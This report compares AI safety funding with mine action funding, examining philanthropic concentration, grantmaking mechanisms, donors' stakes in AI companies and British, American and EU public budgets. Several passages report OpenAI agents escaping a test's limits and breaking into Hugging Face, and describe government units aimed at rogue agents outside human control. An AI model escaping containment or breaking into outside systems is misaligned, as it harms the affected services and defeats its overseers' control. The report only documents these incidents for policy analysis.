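The working group warned that without a fund, more countries would depend on extended deadlines, but said it still had to confirm that no other mechanism would fill the gap. Treaty members gave themselves until their 2026 annual meeting to decide. These meetings take place in late November or early December, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025).

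### Borrowing to finish sooner

Britain also pointed to front-loading, the idea behind the international facility discussed at Wilton Park. The facility would borrow against donors' long-term pledges. GICHD is developing options with British support.

At 4% interest, for example, donors could repay a loan of Guinea-Bissau's $7.6 million in ten yearly payments of about $940,000, or $9.4 million in all, of which $1.8 million is interest. The interest is worth paying if finishing in three years instead of ten saves more than that in offices, equipment, training and injuries. It probably isn't worth paying for a minefield like Madama, where waiting costs little.

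Front-loading suits countries near completion because the total cost is known and the work has an end. Cambodia has a much larger area of suspected land, so the work there has no such limit, but Britain has also paid for financing experiments in the country. Part of a $2.6 million grant to HALO, MAG and APOPO, a charity that trains rats to smell explosives, went to a project called "Minefields to Rice Fields".

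The main obstacle is that a ten-year promise is twice as long as any that donors in the 2010 survey could make. It would also tie up part of a donor's future budget, leaving less for a new crisis like Syria's. But front-loading offers better protection from a freeze than ordinary grants do. If a government stops paying after the facility has borrowed and the deminers have the money, the lenders bear the loss and the cleared land stays cleared. Because of this risk, lenders after 2025 would probably charge more to lend against an American promise unless it were legally binding.

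## Philanthropic money for AI safety

Most mine action donors are governments that answer to parliaments. AI safety depends much more on a few people who made fortunes in technology and can give the money away as they like. Governments also fund some of the work, mostly through their own institutions.

Cari Tuna, one of the largest private donors, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Tuna describes what the money pays for in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. Some of the AI safety grants fund tests of what the newest systems can do, such as whether a model could help someone attack computers. Others fund safeguards, such as research on detecting models that act against their developers' intentions, or think tanks'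 proposals for regulation. Others train people to work in the field. The organisations that receive this money, called grantees, play the part that operators play in mine action.

### Who gives, and how much

Manifund, a website where donors fund AI safety projects, keeps a running list of the field's funders. The table uses the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which leaves out government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

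| Funder | 2025, US$ million | Expected 2026, US$ million | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own funds and investments |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
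| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
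| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors who use its website |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Donors to its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |
| All | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026. The five largest funders account for 97% of the 2025 total and 89% of the expected 2026 total. Mine action funding was less concentrated in 2024, when the United States, the largest donor, gave 26% and the top five donors gave 62%.

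Coefficient's 2026 share is a rough estimate. Its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including engineered pandemics. If $300 million of it goes to risks other than AI, the share falls to 45%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, based on a statement in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. If that $250 million is left out, Coefficient's share rises to 62%. Longview's figure comes from a target on a web page it has since removed.

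Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and BlueDot makes grants of its own. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient. Adding his $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons would raise the share to 56%. But Coefficient also directs money from donors other than him and Tuna. In 2025 this came to more than $200 million, about a fifth of its giving across all causes.

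Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its biggest grants. By November it listed 75 AI grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million. It did not list $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants are worth about as much as the 75 listed ones, so anyone who studies Coefficient's priorities from the database alone may see only half of the money.

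### No casualty register

Dividing mine action funding by casualties shows a 300-fold gap between Ukraine and Myanmar. AI safety funding cannot be measured this way because most of it is meant to prevent disasters that have not happened and may never happen, such as a system escaping its developers' control. Nobody can say with confidence which allocation would reduce the most risk, so a skew in funding is much harder to prove.

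Experienced AI safety researchers disagree about which projects deserve more funding. In May 2026, Dan Braun wrote that jobs and funding reward safe projects over ambitious ones (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). Another researcher, who posts as Buck, replied that one of the field's most ambitious projects, mechanistic interpretability, had probably harmed the field by taking up people who could have done something better. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. A donor who agreed with Braun would spend more on the kind of ambitious work that Buck thinks the field should have done less of.

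Grant records show the same disagreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several outside evaluators where Tallinn's money should go and publishes their answers. In 2025 they worked in a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants, of which 33 had support from only one track and nine from all three. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $754,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the others. Principles of Intelligence, a research group, received about $1 million from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track.

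The tracks had different purposes, which explains some of the gap, although recommenders often backed projects outside their own track. The largest difference was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, which received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. That difference is also the least reliable, because two of the six Main Track recommenders run the institute and may have abstained.

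Funders publish opinions about what is neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. That is about half of one percent of the year's expected giving, which supports the case that few others fund this work but does not show that the work would prevent much harm. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects of four training programmes by research theme. Such a count can show which themes mentors favour, but not whether those themes are good choices.

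The most telling evidence comes from Coefficient, which has told outside donors that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If so, something other than expected benefit keeps Good Ventures from making those grants. There may be a sensible reason, such as a group being safer if Good Ventures does not supply its whole budget. Coefficient was also promoting its advice to donors when it made this claim. Even so, a large funder has in effect described a departure from its own best allocation, which no outsider could have established from the grant records.

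### Countable work, earmarks and publicity

Donors who need to show results might prefer to fund evaluations, which test what a model can do, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A team can publish a benchmark within months, but theoretical work on how to control a system more capable than its makers may take years to produce results, or never produce any.

SFF's 2025 grants don't fit this prediction. METR, Palisade Research, FAR.AI and CivAI, which do much of their work by testing models or demonstrating their dangers, together received $3.2 million, or 9% of the total. Twelve grants worth $3.8 million, or 11%, went to people and groups who do mostly theory. This sorting is rough, and someone else might do it differently, but it shows no strong preference for work with measurable results.

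Tallinn's tastes may be unusual, and SFF gave only 6% of the listed money in 2025, so sorting Coefficient's technical grants in the same way would be a more important test. Tuna's account puts tests of dangerous capabilities first, but they are not necessarily the largest item. Any count would also have to include Redwood and Resolution, which the public list omits, because one grant of $160 million could reverse the result.

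AI safety donors earmark less than mine action donors do. SFF describes nearly all of its 2025 grants as general support, either for an organisation or for a named project within it. Coefficient's three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot was also general support. A demining charity's grant, by contrast, might cover only survey work in one province until March. BlueDot takes five days on average to decide on the small grants it makes itself.

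News coverage does not appear to have prompted the funding, since Tuna dates the first grants to 2015, long before ChatGPT, when most people thought the danger speculative. Donors also fund coverage themselves. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is funding reporting on AI. SFF gave $783,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025, and Tuna lists journalism among Coefficient's tools. Better reporting may help the public judge the danger, but this funding also means that some of the attention that might later persuade governments to fund AI safety began with the same few donors.

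### Donors with money in AI companies

A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a financial interest in how the field spends its money. Safety research that makes products more reliable could raise the value of the shares, while a campaign for strict liability laws or a halt to training could lower it.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, the company whose products it would need to make safer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's AI resilience work, which covers biological and cyber threats, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. All of this work could prevent harm without obviously slowing OpenAI down. The foundation takes no applications for AI safety work. In October it named all 163 recipients of $50 million for American community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).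 A month later it still had not published the AI resilience grants it had been finalising in June, so outsiders cannot check whether it funds any critics of OpenAI.

Anthropic's seven founders may soon give far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the pledges are not legally binding. Giving the shares away would reduce a founder's financial interest in Anthropic but not their power over it, because the founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single share (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*). A founder could therefore fund a group that campaigns for rules on Anthropic while helping to decide how Anthropic responds.

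Older donors have ties to Anthropic too. In 2021 the company announced its first large funding round, led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic among the other investors. Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic supplied about 85% of the listed AI safety money in 2025. Some of these investors may since have sold or given away their shares.

Owning shares does not seem to have made Tallinn a cautious donor. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches, any of which could cost an AI company money. Moskovitz and Tuna's money also supports Redwood, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. These are only a few examples. A fairer test would compare how much donors with and without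 AI shares give to groups that want binding limits on the companies.

In October 2026 Coefficient announced a rule to protect itself from this suspicion. When it or Good Ventures makes a new investment in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Coefficient says the aim is to keep its AI policy grants independent of any profit from companies that the policy would affect. It expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The rule does not cover what other donors own. Astralis goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

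AI companies also fund outside research, sometimes with credits for their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The credits promote Tinker, much as Japan's grants promote Japanese demining machines. Researchers who receive them will tend to choose questions they can study with Tinker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that four AI companies set up in 2023 with philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund has announced no grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

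The donors' shared exposure to AI companies could do more damage than any conflict of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. Even a twentieth of that sum would exceed all the AI safety giving expected in 2026. But Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices.

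Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading companies lose about 80% of their value within two years. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on a draft relayed a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less if AI had stalled. That holds only if prices fall because progress stops. If they fell because a competitor won or a government took over a company's work, safety research would lose its funding while the danger kept growing. The American freeze of 2025 stopped one large mine action donor, but a fall in AI shares could hit most of AI safety's large donors at once.

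### One large funder or two

Some advisers to wealthy donors argue that two funders the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as big. The advisers have a financial interest in this view because they sell advice to the people who would set up the second funder, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A group that gets most of its money from one funder can collapse if a single official there has doubts, and its managers may plan around what that official would like. A subject that the dominant funder overlooks may get no money, and people entering the field may mistake the funder's priorities for the field's. A scandal or a fall in the funder's wealth would affect all its grantees at once. This happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended its founder's giving and left grantees without money they had been promised. One organisation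 also struggles to judge a $100,000 project and a $100 million one equally well, and Coefficient's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

In the earlier example of countries A and B, splitting the money between two donors who choose independently, and who each pick the right country nine times in ten, raises the average number of casualties averted from 8.9 to 9.3. A single donor would have to be right about 97 times in 100 to do as well. The benefit disappears if both donors hire from the same small circle and always agree.

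Defenders of a single large funder reply that good judgement is rare. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams, while the OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people in AI resilience. A second funder would probably hire from the first, or from smaller ones. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Three months later, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor, and two of its AI safety grant competitions had missed their summer dates for announcing winners. His departure may not have caused the delays, but it shows how much a small programme can depend on one person.

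Two funders must also avoid paying for the same thing twice, and they are more likely than one to back something harmful. Suppose a proposed experiment is dangerous and each funder has a 10% chance of failing to notice. The chance that someone pays for it is 10% with one funder, 19% with two independent funders, and 65% with ten. This is a good argument against having dozens of large funders who never speak to each other, but a much weaker one against having two or three who compare notes. A sole funder also has no peer to talk it out of such a mistake.

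The other reply is that few applicants are good enough. A shortage of good applicants would be a reason to doubt the value of more money, but the choice here is how to divide a given sum, and two funders would face the same applicants as one. The evidence of a shortage is also mixed. In 2026, Grantmaking.ai, a project run by Manifund, spent $1 million on 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so the money seems to have run out before the good small projects did. SFF expected to find $14–28 million worth of grants in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million.

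Large grants are harder to place. Coefficient is looking for people to found organisations that could eventually absorb more than $200 million, which suggests that too few exist. Its giving is expected to rise from $409 million to $1 billion, but sceptics doubt that any big grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. By November, the grants on its public list and the three missing from it came to only about $527 million.

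### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process ("S" for simulation) lets one donor draw on the judgement of several recommenders without requiring them to agree. Applicants usually begin with a Speculation Grant, a fast award from one of about 40 people who each control $400,000–500,000 of the fund's money. The award guarantees them a place in the next round. Each recommender then estimates how useful the first dollar to a project would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. Meanwhile, according to the fund, the donor sets similar values for each recommender, based on how much money the donor would trust that person to direct. Software combines all the estimates into a set of grants, which the donor can adjust.

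In a simplified example, one donor has $300,000 and two recommenders score three projects: a testing lab, a theory group and a training course. The first recommender gives 10 points to the first dollar for the lab, with the value of further dollars falling steadily to zero at $250,000, and sees no value in funding the theory group. The second gives the theory group those same scores and sees no value in funding the lab. Both give 7 points to the first dollar for the training course, with the value falling to zero at $175,000.

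If the donor trusts them equally, each directs $150,000 and gives each successive dollar to the project where it scores highest, taking into account what the other has already given. The lab ends up with $125,000, the theory group with $125,000 and the course with $50,000, of which each gives $25,000. The next dollar is then worth 5 points in every project that either of them supports.

| Method | Lab, US$ thousand | Theory group | Course |
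|---|---|---|---|
| S-process, equal trust | 125 | 125 | 50 |
| S-process, first recommender directs $200,000 | 137.5 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Average of the two recommenders' scores | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only what both support | 0 | 0 | 175, with 125 unspent |

A committee that required agreement would fund only the course, which was nobody's favourite. The S-process gives most of the money to the two projects that one person strongly believes in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In a field where experts disagree and nobody can check who is right, that is probably better than funding only projects that nobody objects to, but it also lets one recommender's bad idea through more easily.

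SFF now corrects for this slightly by adding a simulated recommender that averages everyone's scores. In 2025 it directed $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, because many recommenders liked FAR.AI somewhat and few ranked it near the top. Across all grantees, the simulated recommender directed $3.6 million in 2025 and $10.4 million in 2026.

The head of the company that runs the process admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators in the 2026 round, and said that some applications those evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The company now consults a panel of outside organisations about disputed grants, but the panel cannot approve or veto them.

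### Regranting and Lightcone Commons

Regranting means a donor gives someone else a budget and lets that person choose the grants. SFF's Speculation Grants work this way, with a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors, who decide independently and in public, sometimes within days. Coefficient moved its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot in September 2026, which also delegates small decisions to an organisation that makes many of them.

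Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, opens a version of the S-process to any number of donors. Evaluators rank projects, and donors decide which evaluators to follow or choose projects themselves. Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If a donor giving $10 million and another giving $5 million both want to fund a $150,000 project, the first pays $100,000 and the second $50,000. This gives them less reason to wait for someone else to pay. Donors can see the applications and almost all of the evaluations before committing any money. The first round has been decided, and in November the organisers expected it to grant about $45 million.

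Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, and 2% goes to the evaluators they follow. If donors always followed an evaluator, $45 million in grants would generate $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators listed in November. Paying evaluators should attract better ones and give them time to do the work, but it also rewards them for opinions that donors already share.

These schemes do spread judgement beyond the donor. SFF expected its Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million in 2026, but it recommended $31.2 million, half of the round. A donor who only wanted endorsement for decisions already made would not have allowed that.

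SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund do little to diversify the sources of money. Tallinn gave $34.1 million of SFF's 2026 round, and Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient, gave the other $29 million. Moskovitz therefore now supplies almost half the money for the fund that looked most like an alternative to Coefficient. Both donors also support Lightcone Commons. Together, the four organizations expect to give about $128 million in 2026, or 7% of the listed total. If Moskovitz stopped giving, they could not come close to replacing Coefficient, and they would lose money themselves.

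Nate Soares and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025 and are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new platform. Writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz says he has been part of SFF's process four times and calls the platform an urgently needed idea.

To draw in other donors, SFF made $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which grantees collect only if others also give. FAR.AI is an example of a grantee with a broader funding base. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. SFF gave $919,000, about 3% of the total, and $719,000 of that was a matching pledge. FAR.AI could easily survive losing SFF's support, and could perhaps survive losing that of Schmidt Sciences. The announcement does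 not give Coefficient's share, which would matter most.

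## Government money for AI safety

Governments are the only large source of AI safety money that does not depend on AI companies' share prices. They can also do things that no private donor can, such as read secret intelligence, compel a company to hand over information, or ban a product. But their AI safety budgets are smaller than those of philanthropic donors, and ministers justify them mainly on national security grounds.

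### What the public bodies receive

Britain opened the first national AI safety institute in 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most powerful models before companies release them. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The European Union instead has a regulator, the AI Office, which can demand evaluations of general-purpose models and, according to the OECD, fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

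| Public body or programme | Sum | Approximate US$ million | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, starting money | £100m | 135 | From 2023 |
| AISI, added in October 2026 | £120m | 161 | Not given |
| Alignment Project, AISI's grants for research on making AI act as intended | Over £27m | 36 | Not given |
| AISI's Challenge Fund, grants on misuse and system failures | £5m | 7 | From March 2025 |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 54 | Not given |
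| EU AI Office | €46.5m | 55 | 2025 figure |
| CAISI | $11m | 11 | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Canada's institute | C$50m | 36 | Five years from 2024 |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for AISI but doesn't give the number of years it covers. AISI's starting sum and the EU figure come from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, as cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Some rows probably overlap, because AISI may fund part of its grants from its own budget. Japan, South Korea and Singapore run their institutes inside larger public bodies, so separate budgets are hard to find.

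Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which at most $10 million can go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, which quotes the text. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) mistakenly credits CAISI with the full $55 million. It also counts 17 tasks that the Trump administration has given CAISI, so $11 million would provide about $650,000 for each.

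The sums in the table total about $495 million. Even if governments spent all of it in one year, it would be 27% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects private funders to give in 2026. Some of the private money goes to risks other than AI, but not enough to account for the difference.

Public spending on developing AI is many times larger. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. A £1.1 billion plan for chips and computing includes £750 million for one supercomputer, six times AISI's new funding, according to Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms*. SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes a further fund that invests in British AI firms. These programmes may overlap,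 so adding them up could exaggerate the total. The United States shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The law that allowed CAISI up to $10 million also gave $30 million to a shared computing service for AI researchers, according to ARI, an American group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

This gap differs from the skew in mine action, because a supercomputer is supposed to advance science and raise incomes, and safety researchers may use it too. But it does mean that governments could afford far more safety work. Ministers announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technology, according to Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader*. Moving 5% of that to AISI would more than match its £120 million increase.

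### Which risks the budgets name

Britain's October 2026 budget is the most detailed public statement of which AI dangers a government will pay to reduce. HM Treasury announced most of the money on 24 October. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reports two more items from the budget itself: a £40 million unit for AI agents that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million to protect hospitals, schools and councils from cyberattack.

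| Purpose | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 165 | 34% |
| Cyberattacks | 154 | 32% |
| AISI, which works on several risks | 120 | 25% |
| AI agents outside human control | 40 | 8% |

The share for loss of control is between 8% and 33%, depending on how AISI uses its increase. AISI itself made the best argument for a high share when it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The new £40 million unit does not address this problem, because its job is to detect and respond to rogue agents. The Alignment Project does, with a little over £27 million, less than half of the budget's allocation for an AI-run "cyber shield".

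There is a fair case for the present split, because cyberattacks are already hurting people and defenders know how to stop most of them. Extra spending on cyber defence therefore has fairly predictable results, while nobody knows what extra spending on alignment research would achieve. But the same reasoning always favours dangers that have already arrived, and if people do lose control of AI, it may be too late to start the research.

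None of the security items sets aside money specifically for preventing harm to children. The main response has been legal. The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Because a ban leaves companies to pay for most of the prevention, the lack of a dedicated budget is weak evidence of neglect. The ban still has to be enforced, however. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Transformer found that at least two of the office's staff had left for AISI in 2025.

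CAISI's 2027 budget request lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and the vulnerabilities of Chinese models, but does not mention children or loss of control.

### What the new names changed

British ministers said on 14 February 2025 that the AI Security Institute would no longer deal with bias or free speech. On 24 February the technology secretary explained the new emphasis by linking the institute to national security and protection from crime (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the American institute, now CAISI, and said it would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

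The shift towards security began before the British renaming. In November 2024 the government set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research to help Britain stay ahead in what it called a "new AI arms race" (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). The lab started with £8.22 million, and its partners included GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, according to Sims.

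The first grants under AISI's new name kept to the same theme. In March 2025 the UK government presented the £5 million Challenge Fund as a matter of national security and of public confidence, which it hoped would speed up the use of AI. Later funding for loss of control was much larger. The Alignment Project is worth at least five times as much as the Challenge Fund, and the unit for rogue agents eight times as much. On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called human control over AI the core principle that nations should rally behind. Britain, then, kept its focus on loss of control after the name change but dropped bias. Neither institute seems to publish its spending by risk, so outsiders can't measure how much money moved between risks.

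### Rivalry with China

The strategic interest is explicit in the American budget request, which would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million to promote American AI abroad and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It also assigns CAISI to analyse advanced Chinese models. Total funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with the part outside CAISI falling by about 16%.

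CAISI's supporters in Congress use similar arguments. The lawmakers' letter *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asks for full funding of NIST's AI testing to keep America's "edge". A bipartisan draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, though Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Appeals to rivalry probably help to enlarge CAISI's budget, just as security interests lead states outside the Mine Ban Treaty to fund mine action.

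It is harder to tell whether rivalry also distorts CAISI's work. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models and remove their safeguards, and no one can recall them afterwards, so a tester with no interest in geopolitics would examine them too. A count of CAISI's evaluations by developer would help show whether Chinese models get more attention than American models that are at least as dangerous, as they would if rivalry determined what CAISI tests.

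British ministers also speak of a race. In the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, warned against letting countries "whose values may differ from ours" own the technology. In Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the technology secretary rejected a pause in AI development as "a double betrayal" and cited AISI as a model of how government should work. HM Treasury presented the October package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries.

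The spending only partly matches this language. Money for chips and British AI firms serves self-reliance directly, but the safety funding relies heavily on American companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, two-thirds of the "up to £300mn" in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The companies set the price of the credits, so the gift costs them less than its face value. By planning the lab around American models, the government put other goals ahead of independence.

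Such ties could influence public money, because AISI tests the products of companies that help pay for its grants. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons, raised a related worry in a letter to the AI minister, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop Anthropic from learning commercial secrets through ARIA.

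No study has tested statistically whether strategic interests influence how governments allocate AI safety funding. Fink and Redaelli could separate the effects of politics and need on disaster relief because they had 270 disasters to compare, but only a handful of governments fund AI safety, and most of them spend the money at home.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Ruberry (*Trump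 unveils AI task force*, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, as its co-leader.

The task force appears to have no published budget. It may not need much of one, since its members run departments with staff and money, and a group this senior could push those departments to spend more on AI risks. It could equally hold meetings and change nothing. The final 2027 budget for CAISI, which does the public testing, would be a better sign of whether spending is changing than the intelligence agencies' budgets, because the government keeps most details of those secret. The first House version gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president had asked for.

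### Money after publicised harms

Several AI incidents made headlines before the British budget. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to the minister to ask what this meant for Britain's safety rules, whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary promises were still enough. None of these questions was about money. By October, incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had put governments under pressure to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

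The £40 million unit for agents operating outside their intended controls closely matches the Hugging Face incident and came three months after it, so the two are probably linked. The largest item, £165 million for biological threats, is harder to link to recent news because no known biological attack with AI had been reported. Cyberattacks received slightly less. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) also describes the package as a defence against both health and security threats.

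It is harder to tell whether the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 affected funding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported that month. The £154 million for cyber defence came a month before that statement, while attacks were already rising. Officials may have been responding to attacks they already knew about, or they may have drawn up the plans in the spring. After an attack hit the work and pensions ministry in late November, Prime Minister Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it and called for an international agreement, to be reached through the G20 in 2027. Any money that follows will appear in a later budget.

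Governments also responded differently to the same news. Britain announced money, the United States announced a task force, and the EU was already relying on law. CAISI's requested funding increase appeared on NIST's slides in June, before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot explain the request.

Officials told Scott, Bunce and Wright that news coverage affects emergency reserves but not annual budgets. Britain's AI money came through the annual budget, so either ministers had already planned most of it, or they respond more to danger at home than to danger abroad.

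Officials learn little from television coverage of an earthquake that their embassies could not tell them, but the Hugging Face incident was new evidence about how well companies contain their systems. A government that raised its budget because of it may have been responding to need. Skew would come from the incidents that nobody publicises, such as a dangerous ability that a company finds in testing and keeps secret. No published study has examined whether publicised AI harms change public budgets, and a test like the one with the Olympics would need many more incidents than have happened so far.

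### Countries without an institute

Most countries have no AI safety institute. When ten members founded an international network of such institutes in November 2024, Kenya was the only African member and none was from Latin America. A gap like that in mine action leaves people in danger, because clearing a field in Ukraine doesn't protect a farmer in Chad. But if AISI discovers how to stop a model from helping attackers and publishes the method, every country can benefit at no extra cost.

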